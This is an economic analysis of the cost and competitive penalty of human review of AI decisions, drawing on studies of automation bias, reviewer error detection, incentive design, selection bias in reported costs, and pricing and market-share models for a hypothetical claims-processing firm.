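Both averages use the better of the human and the AI as the benchmark. A firm whose rival uses AI without human review needs a comparison with the AI alone. The two benchmarks are the same only where the AI outperforms the human.

Several medical studies planted errors to see whether doctors would notice them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage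 points.

Only half the cases contained errors, so if the other half were unaffected, the fall on the flawed cases was about twice the overall fall. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the errors. Because the trial had no group without AI, it cannot show whether doctors did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none.

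Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring a detection rate. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a detection rate of 25% to 35%. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

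Misleading advice can also make experts worse at a task they normally do well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

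People do better on some other tasks. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes by 88%, from 63.6% to 7.8%. Garbled dictation may be easier to spot than a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded procedures that nobody had performed. Five of the six doctors who reviewed that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced missed it.

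The table puts these detection rates into the claims example, with its 3% error rate and $4.00 review cost.

| Task and reviewers | Share of errors caught | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | $673 |
| Replies to patients, primary care doctors | 25–35% | $381–$533 |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 46% | $293 |
| Claims example | 60% | $222 |
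| Speech-recognition notes | 88% | $152 |

None of these detection rates would make review profitable for a firm that loses $150 per error. If the firm lost the full $400, review would be profitable at any detection rate above about 33%. The rates come from other tasks, mostly simulations in which errors were far more common than 3%. Doctors in a simulation also know that no patient will suffer. Detection in ordinary work could be better or worse. Large field measurements with a known number of errors would be more useful than any of these studies.

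Results from radiology also raise a problem for firms that send only doubtful cases to people. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy said that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average. Confident predictions helped, but when the AI was uncertain, radiologists who saw its prediction did worse than those who did not. If claims reviewers behave the same way, a firm might get better results by hiding the AI's answers in the cases it sends them.

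*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about disclosure. The best policy in its analysis automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Dividing the cases this way produced most of the benefit, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. A firm could test the policy with and without the prediction on its own claims at little cost.

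### Keeping reviewers attentive

Reviewers may also catch few errors because careful checking brings them little reward. If the AI is usually right, a reviewer who approves everything will usually be right too, so motivating careful work becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a firm that cannot see how hard a reviewer is trying and pays according to whether the final decision is correct. With simple bonuses, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows in proportion to 1 / *e*, where *e* is the AI's error rate. More complicated accuracy-based rules may slow the growth, but the pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

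Suppose claims reviewers would check carefully only if paid an extra $1 a claim, and careful checking raises their detection rate from zero to 60%. At a 3% error rate, this raises the chance of a correct final decision from 97% to 98.8%. A bonus for correct decisions would have to be about $56 to make that improvement worth $1 to the reviewer. That is more than the firm's whole fee of $50, and the firm would pay the bonus on almost every claim, including those where the reviewer did nothing useful. At a 0.3% error rate, the bonus would have to be about $556.

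Most firms pay wages instead of such bonuses, and some reviewers work carefully out of professional pride. A firm can also dismiss reviewers who miss too many errors, although finding them may take years when errors are rare. The paradox still explains why a firm could pay for six minutes of touch time and get very little checking.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, says a firm might respond by delaying adoption, relying on the AI alone or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The cost is lower if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail, because they can concentrate on those cases.

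An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggests the same. In Ethan Mollick's account, which Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications, and those with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one.

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant some wrong AI decisions, for which it already knows the right answer, among the files and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the firm plants, regardless of how often the AI fails by itself. If the claims firm planted errors in 5% of the files, a bonus of about $33 per planted error caught would be enough. That averages $1 a claim at any AI error rate, plus about 20 cents for reviewing the extra files.

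A bounty for each AI error that a reviewer corrects would also cost about $1 a claim on average in this example, because the firm would rarely pay it. But reviewers could then gain by disputing correct decisions, so the firm would have to verify every change. As errors became rarer, the bounty would have to grow, and a reviewer's pay would depend more on luck.

Attention is only part of the problem, because reviewers also need to keep the skill to recognise an error. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who learn when they deal with AI failures and lose skill when they leave the work to the AI. The share of work they must do actively to maintain their skill is:

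Minimum share = *g* / (*a* × *p* + *g*)

Here, *p* is the AI's failure rate, *a* is how fast people learn from failures and *g* is how fast unused skill fades. If skill fades a tenth as fast as people learn from failures, they need to work actively on half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time. Checking correct answers may also teach people something, which would lower these shares. Touch time on individual claims does not include this practice, so it would be a further cost of review.

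### Counting the errors caught

The share of decisions that reviewers change can rise while the value of review falls. In the claims example, reviewers change the decision on 1.8% of claims, always correctly. If they also overturned one correct decision in 200, the logged share would rise to 2.3%, but the review would be worth 73 cents less.

Doctors differ widely in how much they edit AI-written notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Some of the difference came from their specialties, but much of it probably reflected personal style. The figures covered only 960 of 7,545 notes.

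Many edits also have nothing to do with errors. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight people examined the edits from 200 patient visits. Most of the edits concerned clinical facts such as symptoms, prescriptions and test orders. Some corrected mistakes, while others added specialist detail, expressed how certain a diagnosis was or shortened the text. Counting changed words would not separate corrections, such as a fixed dose, from changes in style.

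A blind audit can separate these cases. The firm takes a random sample of finished claims and gives an expert both the AI's original decision and the final one, without saying which is which. The expert's verdicts show how often the AI was wrong, how many of its errors the reviewers corrected, and how many correct decisions they changed to wrong ones. The firm then has every rate in the net-value formula and needs only the costs.

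The main difficulty is that the audit would need many claims. At a 3% error rate, 1,000 claims would contain only about 30 AI errors. If reviewers had corrected 18 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 78%, and the break-even error cost between about $170 and $320.

Planting errors is a cheaper way to measure detection. With 300 planted errors, the same result would give a detection rate between about 54% and 66%. If reviewers miss any, the firm has to remove them before they reach a customer. Planted errors also don't measure how often the AI is wrong in normal use, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes, which look more natural but are harder to collect.

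The choice of which errors to plant also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A claims firm that planted only wrong amounts would not learn whether its reviewers notice a missing document. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have scored well.

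Auditors make mistakes too. While testing AI tools on financial documents, Ahuja found that one of his own answer keys was wrong. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, and another had appeared perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. His automatic checks had missed the problem, which he found only after investigating an implausible result. A firm can reduce this risk by having a second expert examine every case where the auditor disagrees with both the AI and the reviewer.

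## Which firms report oversight costs

The selection bias that sceptics warn about can make the public figures understate or overstate the cost of review, depending on why firms are missing from them.

### Four filters between a cost and a published figure

The public learns a firm's review cost only if the firm adopts review, keeps it, stays in business, measures the cost, and publishes the result.

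Firms that expect review to be expensive are less likely to adopt it, so the average cost among adopters tends to be lower than it would be across all firms. Hospitals and banks may be exceptions, because laws or clients can require them to check difficult cases regardless of cost. A sample with many such firms could overstate the cost for a typical firm.

Survival also lowers the average, since the firms that dropped review or closed may be those for which it was ruinous.

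Estimates of the competitive penalty based on measured costs are probably too high, because firms that spend more on review are more likely to measure it. A firm with full-time reviewers can look up what it pays them, while one whose managers glance at a few outputs between other tasks may never record the time they spend. Firms that find review cheap also have little reason to study it. Some unmeasured review is expensive, though, especially when senior employees do it.

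Firms have different incentives to publish oversight costs. Companies that sell automation gain from high estimates of the cost of human review, as do firms lobbying against review requirements. Companies that sell oversight tools gain from reports of the benefits of review. A firm that has quietly stopped checking its AI's decisions would probably prefer not to publish.

In the invented example below, review would make up 5% of total cost at 60 firms and 25% at another 40.

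| Stage | Firms at 5% | Firms at 25% | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 60 | 40 | 13% |
| Adopted review | 60 | 20 | 10% |
| Kept it and stayed in business | 60 | 10 | 7.9% |
| Measured the cost | 15 | 10 | 13% |
| Appear in an automation seller's case studies | 0 | 10 | 25% |
| Appear in an oversight seller's case studies | 15 | 0 | 5% |

The firms that measured their costs have the same average as all 100 firms only because the errors happen to cancel out. The two sellers could publish averages of 25% and 5% without falsifying anything. The claims firm from the earlier example, where review is 9% of total cost, would look efficient compared with the 25% average and wasteful compared with the 5% average.

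### What published surveys can support

Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, announced in January 2026 that nearly 40% of the time people save with AI goes on rework. Its full report, *Beyond Productivity*, gives a figure of about 37%. PwC's *Human oversight* (2026) presents a survey that CIO.com, a publication for technology executives, conducted with PwC's British arm. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked technical workers how much AI helped them.

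| Survey | Who answered | Questions | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3,200 people who use AI or encounter it at work, in organisations with revenue of at least $100 million | Weekly hours saved with AI, and weekly hours spent fixing poor AI output from others | Not disclosed |
| CIO.com for PwC | Decision-makers, number not disclosed | Wording not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| METR | 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and others | How AI changed the speed and value of their work | About 2% of people contacted by email, much higher among METR's staff and contacts |

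Workday divided the total hours respondents spent fixing AI output by the total hours they saved, using the midpoint of the range each person chose. The two totals cover different work, because respondents reported the time AI saved on their own tasks but the time they spent repairing AI output that others had sent them. Half the respondents were directors or above, who may receive more drafts than they send, which would raise the ratio.

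The result also depends on people's estimates of the time they saved. If they saved half as much as they thought, the 37% would become 74%. The sample leaves out people who gave up on AI because its output took too long to fix, and including them might raise the time lost.

Workday asked about clarifying, correcting and rewriting poor output, but not about reading output that turns out to be fine, which takes up most of a reviewer's time when errors are rare. Yet in its press release, Workday (2026) lists verification as part of the lost time. The company also blames "generic tools" for the problem and presents its own products as a way to avoid it, so a high figure helps its sales.

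The 37% is a share of time saved, so it cannot be used as review's share of total cost. Workday also estimates that highly engaged employees lose 1.5 weeks a year to fixing AI output, or only about 3% of the year. The survey supports the modest conclusion that AI users at large organisations believe they spend a noticeable amount of time fixing AI output. It has no data on whether their employers lost customers.

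Accounts of Workday's survey differ in some details. Workday writes in one place that 77% of a group of heavy users check AI output more rigorously than human work, and in another that 77% check it at least as rigorously. IT Brew's *AI rework is a nagging problem, even as technology booms* describes the 3,200 respondents as leaders and employees in the tech sector, but the survey was not limited to that sector and included people in human resources, operations and marketing.

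The PwC survey gives no figure for what oversight cost. In it, 93% of decision-makers considered AI oversight important or critical, but only 7% had it consistently embedded across their organisation. When asked what human involvement had improved most, 53% chose accuracy, 19% customer outcomes and 11% operational resilience. PwC does not disclose whether respondents could answer that it had improved nothing.

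An earlier American survey by PwC (2025) is easier to assess because PwC published the question and the number of business leaders who answered it (310). PwC asked about the biggest benefits that organisations "can gain" from responsible AI, so the answers are opinions about what is possible. The chart leaves out respondents who answered "None".

PwC sells advice on AI oversight. In its webinar *Drive successful AI through good governance, oversight and accountability*, PwC UK's technology chief says the firm puts human checks into its clients' processes, and she calls governance a competitive advantage. In the CIO.com survey, many executives say they value oversight, but few say they apply it consistently. The survey doesn't show that firms with more oversight earn more.

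Surveys can also appear to disagree because they measure different things. Greenberg's *Human-in-the-loop Still in 69% of AI Decisions as Adoption Soars* reports that Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 842 technology leaders and found a human check in 69% of AI-powered decisions. That is compatible with PwC's 7%, since a firm can check most of its decisions without having a consistent policy.

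METR discloses that its survey had a very low response rate and warns of significant selection bias. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and, depending on the question, producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered an earlier experiment in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

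METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed very large gains. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. The survey asked how people review AI's work, but METR had not analysed those answers when it published.

### When participants choose the tasks

Researchers usually have to guess why people are missing from their data, but METR (2026) could ask the participants when selection made one of its experiments unreliable.

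In METR's first study, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR began a larger experiment in August that eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

By then many developers had become used to AI agents. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours. Another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

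The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes these estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, because the people and tasks missing from the study were the ones AI would have helped most. It calls the data an unreliable signal and is redesigning the study.

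This bias can be large. Suppose AI would save 5% of the time on tasks that take 70 hours without it, and 60% on tasks that take 30 hours. The overall saving is 21.5%. If developers withhold the second group from the experiment, the measured saving is 5%, however carefully the researchers assign the remaining tasks.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct METR's data for missing tasks and developers. Its assumptions about them raise the average speedup from about 6% to 20%. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI, so the 20% shows how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

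A trial of human review could have the same selection problem and understate what review saves. Suppose the claims firm planned to send out a random half of its claims unreviewed, but let managers exclude any claim that looked risky from the trial. If they excluded half the claims, and that half contained 90% of the errors, the error rate among the rest would be 0.6%. Review would appear to save 54 cents a claim, although it saves an average of $2.70 across all claims.

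METR is considering several changes, including shorter experiments with higher pay and a fixed set of tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would prevent developers from choosing between tasks, but it might put off even more of them and would make the results less precise. The claims firm can solve the problem more easily by drawing the random sample before managers see the claims, and keeping any claim managers insist on reviewing in its original group when it compares the results.

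### Bounds and selection models

When data are missing, the safest calculation is to work out the highest and lowest averages they allow. Suppose 20 of 100 firms report their review costs, and review makes up an average of 12% of their total cost. If the other 80 could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, the average for all 100 lies between:

- Lowest = (0.2 × 12%) + (0.8 × 0%) = 2.4%
- Highest = (0.2 × 12%) + (0.8 × 30%) = 26.4%

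The claims firm's 9% falls inside this range, so the firm cannot tell whether its costs are above or below average. A survey of 1,000 firms with the same response rate would give the same range. To narrow it, researchers need more firms to respond or a good reason to rule out extreme values. If accounting records showed that every firm that did not respond had costs between 5% and 20%, the range would shrink to between 6.4% and 18.4%.

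The calculation also has to include every relevant firm. Suppose another 25 firms had dropped review or closed, and review could have been anywhere from 0% to 60% of their costs. Review's average share of costs across all 125 firms would then lie between 1.9% and 33.1%.

Lijo uses bounds to reinterpret METR's first study. Developers did each of the 246 tasks only once, either with or without AI, so no one knows how long the same task would have taken the other way. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the average effect, but the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. Similarly, a randomised trial at the claims firm could estimate what review saves on average, but not the share of claims on which it pays for itself.

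Following up a random sample of the silent firms can provide much more information than a larger survey. If researchers contacted 20 of the 80 at random and the answers averaged 18%, the best estimate for all 100 firms would be 16.8%. This estimate would have a margin of error of a few percentage points, and it would be reliable only if nearly all of the 20 answered.

Without a follow-up, researchers can try a selection model, which estimates how firms that report differ from those that don't. One equation predicts whether a firm reports, another predicts its costs, and the model allows unmeasured factors to affect both. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s. A selection model requires basic facts about the firms that don't report, such as their size and industry. It also needs a variable that affects whether a firm reports but not its review costs. Without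 such a variable, the estimates depend heavily on an assumption about the unmeasured factors, usually that they follow a bell curve.

Researchers can create the necessary difference in reporting rates by offering a randomly chosen half of the firms a payment for reporting. Suppose that 20% of firms report without the payment, with an average oversight cost of 12%, and 40% report with it, with an average of 14%. If the payment discourages no firm from reporting, the firms it persuaded must average 16%, which suggests that reluctant firms have higher costs.

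The other 60% still have not reported. If they resemble the firms that the payment persuaded, the average for all firms is 15.2%. If costs keep rising with reluctance at the same rate, the average is 20%. The payment shows the direction of the bias, but how far the pattern continues is an assumption. With only 100 firms, the difference between 12% and 14% could also be due to chance, so a real study would need many more.

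### Audits, records and staggered changes

An audit avoids the problem of firms choosing whether to measure and publish. The auditor picks firms at random from a complete list and measures their review costs the same way. This usually requires legal authority, because firms with something to hide could otherwise refuse. The auditor should also use an old list, such as all the claims handlers licensed three years ago, to find firms that have since dropped review. Firms that have closed are harder to include because the auditor can no longer time their reviews.

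Administrative records, such as tax filings and licence registers, cover many closed firms. They can show how many people a firm employed, what it sold and when it left the market. But they seldom identify human review, so they are more useful for studying what happened to a firm than for measuring its review costs. A payroll record, for example, may list a reviewer as a claims handler, and it will not show how many minutes the reviewer spent on each decision.

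When a firm introduces review at different times in different offices, comparing the offices can separate the effect of review from other changes in the firm's costs. Suppose the claims firm introduces review at its northern office in April and at its southern office in July. Between March and May, the cost per claim rises from $40.00 to $44.50 in the north and from $40.00 to $40.30 in the south. If costs at the two offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount, review added $4.20 per claim.

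That assumption fails if the firm started with the northern office because it had experienced staff with time to spare. Review would then look cheaper than it would be elsewhere. Researchers can check whether the offices' costs moved together before April, though it would be better still if the firm introduced review to its offices in random order. Researchers should also avoid comparing against an office that has recently introduced review, since its costs may still be changing as reviewers learn.

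Comparing separate firms carries the further risk that a change at one affects its competitors, as in the carbon-market study described earlier. Researchers can combine the methods, using records to identify firms that dropped review or closed, audits to measure costs at firms still using it, and staggered changes to estimate how much of a cost increase review caused.

### Cost forecasts before and after a rule

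Forecasts of review costs have their own biases. Governments have long seen this in their forecasts of what pollution and workplace-safety rules will cost. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared such forecasts with later studies of the same rules. The forecasts overestimated total cost for 12 of the 25 rules and underestimated it for six. According to Simpson's summary, their expanded 2000 study found overestimates for about half of 28 rules and underestimates for three.

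New technology explains some of the overestimates. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide emissions in 1990, industry estimates of the cost reached $1,500 a ton. By the time Harrington and colleagues wrote, firms could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150. Some forecasts were also too high because agencies deliberately estimated the maximum cost or softened a rule without updating the forecast. Companies also have more reason to complain about a forecast that is too low than about one that is too high.

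Harrington and colleagues found that many forecasts of total cost were too high because firms cut pollution by less than expected. Forecasts of the benefits were probably too high for the same reason. For rules from the two main American agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as too high. Forecasts of the total cost of human review could be too high for a similar reason. If forecasters assume that firms will check every decision and firms check only half, they will overstate both the total cost and the number of errors caught, even if their estimate of the cost per review is right.

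Forecasts by the regulated companies are less reliable. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) describes a study by Hart Hodges that focused on industry estimates for 12 rules. All 12 were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. A claims industry that opposed mandatory review might produce similarly high forecasts.

People who want a project to go ahead tend to underestimate its cost. Harrington and colleagues cite research on American rail projects in which local officials grossly underestimated construction costs. This can happen even when everyone is honest, because a planner who picks the cheapest option will often pick one whose cost somebody has underestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse. A firm that asks five suppliers to price a review system and accepts the lowest price takes the same risk.

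Simpson warns that frequent overestimates do not prove that forecasts are biased. Suppose a rule has a four-in-five chance of costing $80 million and a one-in-five chance of costing $180 million. The correct forecast is the average, $100 million, but it will be too high four times out of five. The ratio of forecast to actual cost will also average 1.11, which looks like an overestimate of 11%. Real costs may well be distributed this way, with many modest outcomes and a few very expensive ones.

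To allow for this, Simpson used a different statistical test on 18 pairs of forecasts and later estimates, and could not rule out that the forecasts were right on average. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a real bias. He thinks the larger problem is that individual forecasts are often far from the eventual cost.

Later reviews find a weaker tendency to overestimate costs. Simpson reports that in 2005 the US Office of Management and Budget compared forecast costs with actual costs for 40 rules and found 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 forecasts that were about right. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons in nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

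These reviews suffer from selection bias too. The budget office used the rules for which it could find data, and nine of its cases came from Harrington and colleagues, so the two reviews are not independent. Morgenstern lists selection as a limitation of his study. Regulators have little incentive to check their past forecasts, since the results can be embarrassing, and independent researchers have done most of the detailed work. Even in 2023, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, by Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, drew on peer-reviewed studies of only 13 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

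The agency has used random selection to deal with part of this problem. *Ex Ante Costs versus Ex Post Costs of the Large Municipal Waste* examines a rule for waste incinerators drawn at random from 42 economically significant rules issued between 1995 and 2005. A regulator that required human review could likewise choose at random which requirements to re-examine. It would also need to record firms' costs before the requirements took effect, including those of firms that later closed.

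## From a cost and speed gap to prices, market share and survival

A claims firm with an unbiased estimate of its review costs still has to work out how much of them it can add to its fee and how many insurers would then leave. The answers depend on its rival and customers as well as its reviewers, and small changes in the assumptions can turn an estimated loss of market share into a gain.

### Pass-through and price elasticity

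Pass-through is the change in price divided by the change in cost. Review adds $1.30 to the cost of a claim, after subtracting what it saves by catching errors. If the firm raises its $50 fee by 65 cents, pass-through is 50%. With full pass-through, the fee rises to $51.30 and the firm keeps its $10 margin. With no pass-through, the fee stays at $50 and the margin falls to $8.70.

The effect of a higher fee on sales depends on the price elasticity. At an elasticity of −5, a firm that raises its fee by 1% would lose about 5% of its claims, assuming its rival's fee stays the same. If both firms raised their fees together, insurers would have little reason to switch, so the elasticity for the whole market is much closer to zero. An analyst who uses a market-wide elasticity for a single firm will underestimate how many customers it could lose.

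Few firms know their own elasticity, because measuring it well means experimenting with prices. A profit margin can stand in for it if the firm has already found its most profitable price, which is also what Pierson assumed about hamburger restaurants. Raising the $50 fee by 1% would earn the claims firm another 50 cents on every claim it kept and lose it $10 on every claim that left. At the most profitable fee the gain and the loss cancel out, so the firm must expect to lose about five claims in every hundred. The general rule is:

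Price elasticity = −1 / margin as a share of price

A 20% margin therefore implies an elasticity of −5.

The margin in this rule is the price minus the cost of one more sale, a cost that accounts don't always report. If $10 of the firm's $40 were rent and other costs that don't change with the number of claims, the true margin would be 40% and the elasticity −2.5. The rule also misleads when a firm has not chosen its most profitable price. A new firm that charges very little to attract its first customers has a thin margin, so the rule would wrongly imply that those customers are extremely sensitive to price.

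### Market share in the claims example

If the firm passes on the whole $1.30 and the rival's fee stays at $50, the firm's service costs insurers $2.30 more per claim than the rival's, including $1.00 for the five-hour delay at the assumed $0.20 an hour.

The logit model used for the hamburger restaurants can turn this into a market share. With two firms that are otherwise equally attractive, and no other way for insurers to get their claims decided, it reduces to:

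Reviewing firm's share = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*a* × *D*))

Here *D* is the disadvantage in dollars, *a* is how strongly customers react to each dollar, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. In this model the elasticity equals −*a* × price × (1 − share), so an elasticity of −5, a fee of $50 and a starting share of 50% give *a* = 0.2. With a disadvantage of $2.30, *a* × *D* is 0.46, and the reviewing firm's share falls from 50% to 38.7%.

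Using the elasticity alone gives almost the same result as the logit model. The disadvantage is 4.6% of the fee, so the firm would lose about 23% of its sales and end up with 38.5% of the market. The two methods differ more when the disadvantage is large. If it were $15 a claim, the elasticity would imply an impossible 150% loss of sales, while the logit model would leave the firm with about 5% of the market.

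The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. It assumes a market of one million claims a year, where each firm earned $5 million before fixed costs when neither used review. Both firms pass on their costs in full, except where the firm absorbs the cost.

| Assumption changed | Disadvantage per claim | Market share | Margin per claim | Annual earnings before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
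| None | $2.30 | 38.7% | $10.00 | $3.87 million |
| Elasticity is −2 | $2.30 | 45.4% | $10.00 | $4.54 million |
| Elasticity is −10 | $2.30 | 28.5% | $10.00 | $2.85 million |
| Analyst ignores errors caught | $5.00 | 26.9% | $10.00 | $2.69 million |
| Firm absorbs the net cost | $1.00 | 45.0% | $8.70 | $3.92 million |
| An hour's delay costs $0.40 | $3.30 | 34.1% | $10.00 | $3.41 million |
| AI's error rate falls to 1% | $4.10 | 30.6% | $10.00 | $3.06 million |
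| Firms bear the full $400 per error | −$2.20 | 60.8% | $10.00 | $6.08 million |

Ignoring the errors that review catches roughly doubles the estimated loss of market share, from 11 percentage points to 23. Full liability would favor the reviewing firm because it would raise the unreviewed rival's costs by $7.50 a claim. The rival's fee would rise to $57.50, while the reviewing firm could charge $54.30. Insurers would still dislike the delay, but the lower fee would more than make up for it.

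Absorbing the cost saves the firm a good deal of market share but hardly changes its earnings. This is partly a feature of the logit model, in which a firm passes on a fraction of any small cost increase equal to one minus its market share. A firm with half the market therefore passes on about half the increase, and it discounts its price by about 50 cents for every dollar that the delay costs customers. If the rival's fee stayed at $50, the reviewing firm would do best to raise its own by only about 22 cents, which would leave it with 43.9% of the market. Assuming full pass-through makes the calculation easy but contradicts the assumption behind the elasticity of −5 that firms choose their most profitable prices.

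Changing both the elasticity and the treatment of errors widens the range considerably. With an elasticity of −10, the firm would have 12% of the market if an analyst ignored the errors that review catches, and 71% if firms bore the full cost of their errors. The touch time recorded in the review log would be six minutes in both cases.

The firm can also reduce its disadvantage by hiring enough reviewers to cut the delay to an hour and a half, which would raise its market share from 38.7% to about 40.7%. The selective review described earlier, in which the AI picks out the half of claims that contain 90% of its errors, would raise the share to 49.7%. The firm's costs would then be 43 cents below its rival's, and the average cost of delay would fall to 50 cents because only half the claims have to wait, leaving a net disadvantage of 7 cents.

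### What the two-firm model leaves out

The rival is unlikely to keep its fee at $50, because its most profitable fee is higher once it has more customers. If both firms keep adjusting until neither wants to change its price, the rival charges $50.83 and the reviewing firm $50.59. The reviewing firm then has 46.2% of the market and earns $4.29 million, while the rival earns $5.83 million. The rival takes part of its advantage as profit, which limits the reviewing firm's losses. A rival that cared more about growth than profit could keep its fee low and take more of the market.

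Prices may not settle at a single stable set when customers differ. Pierson studied a logit model with several groups of customers and found that a stable set of prices is guaranteed if each firm would attract less than half of the potential customers in every group when charging the highest price it could sensibly choose. A somewhat stricter condition guarantees that there is only one such set. A market with two firms could easily fail to meet either condition, and a forecast of its prices would then depend on more than costs and elasticities.

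The reviewing firm may also respond by dropping review. Both firms would then have the same costs and half the market each again, and the rival's extra profit would disappear. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) describe a similar outcome in a theoretical model of firms that replace workers with more productive AI. Each firm expects to gain market share by automating more than its rivals, but when identical firms all do this, the gains cancel out. The firms end up worse off than if they had all held back, because laid-off workers buy less from them. Claims firms sell to insurers, so this loss of demand would hardly affect them. But each would still have a reason to drop review first, since it could earn $5.83 million instead of $5 million until the other did the same.

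A rule that required both firms to review every claim would remove that reason. Each firm would add the extra $1.30 cost to its fees, and each would still have half the market and earn $5 million. The competitive penalty would be zero, even though review cost as much as before. Insurers would pay higher fees and wait longer. In practice, some might start handling claims themselves or send them to a country without the rule, and both firms would then lose business.

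Switching costs slow the loss of customers. An insurer that sends the reviewing firm 10,000 claims a year would gain $23,000 a year by moving to the rival, counting both the lower fee and the shorter wait. If connecting its systems to the rival cost $60,000, it would need more than two and a half years to recover the money. It might stay, particularly if it expected the reviewing firm to become faster. Switching costs also make it harder to win customers back, so a firm that loses them during a temporary backlog may not recover quickly.

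Some buyers may value review enough to pay for it. In the example, reviewers save people other than the firm an average of $4.50 a claim. If half that saving went to the insurer, review would be worth $2.25 a claim to it, almost enough to cancel the $2.30 disadvantage. But the insurer would have to know this, and without an audit it might reasonably suspect that the firm was charging for six minutes of rubber-stamping.

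### Whether a lasting gap drives a firm out

A firm that loses market share does not necessarily have to close. Suppose the claims firm also has fixed costs of $4 million a year, so that it made a profit of $1 million before it introduced review. Whether it remained profitable would depend on how its rival set prices. If the firm passed the full cost of review on to its customers and the rival kept its fee at $50, the firm would lose about $130,000 a year. If both firms adjusted their fees, it would make a profit of about $290,000.

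Large differences in efficiency are common among firms that survive. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviews research on total factor productivity, the amount a producer makes from given quantities of labour, equipment and materials. Within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes on average 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same inputs. Research on China and India found ratios of more than five to one.

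Review is a modest handicap by comparison. It raises the claims firm's costs by about 3% after counting the savings from avoided errors, or 10% before. A firm with better managers or software than its rival could make up the difference. The comparison is loose, because a claims firm is not a factory and measured productivity also reflects factors the researchers could not observe, such as the quality of the workers. But productivity differences this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that competition quickly removes every firm whose costs are slightly above average.

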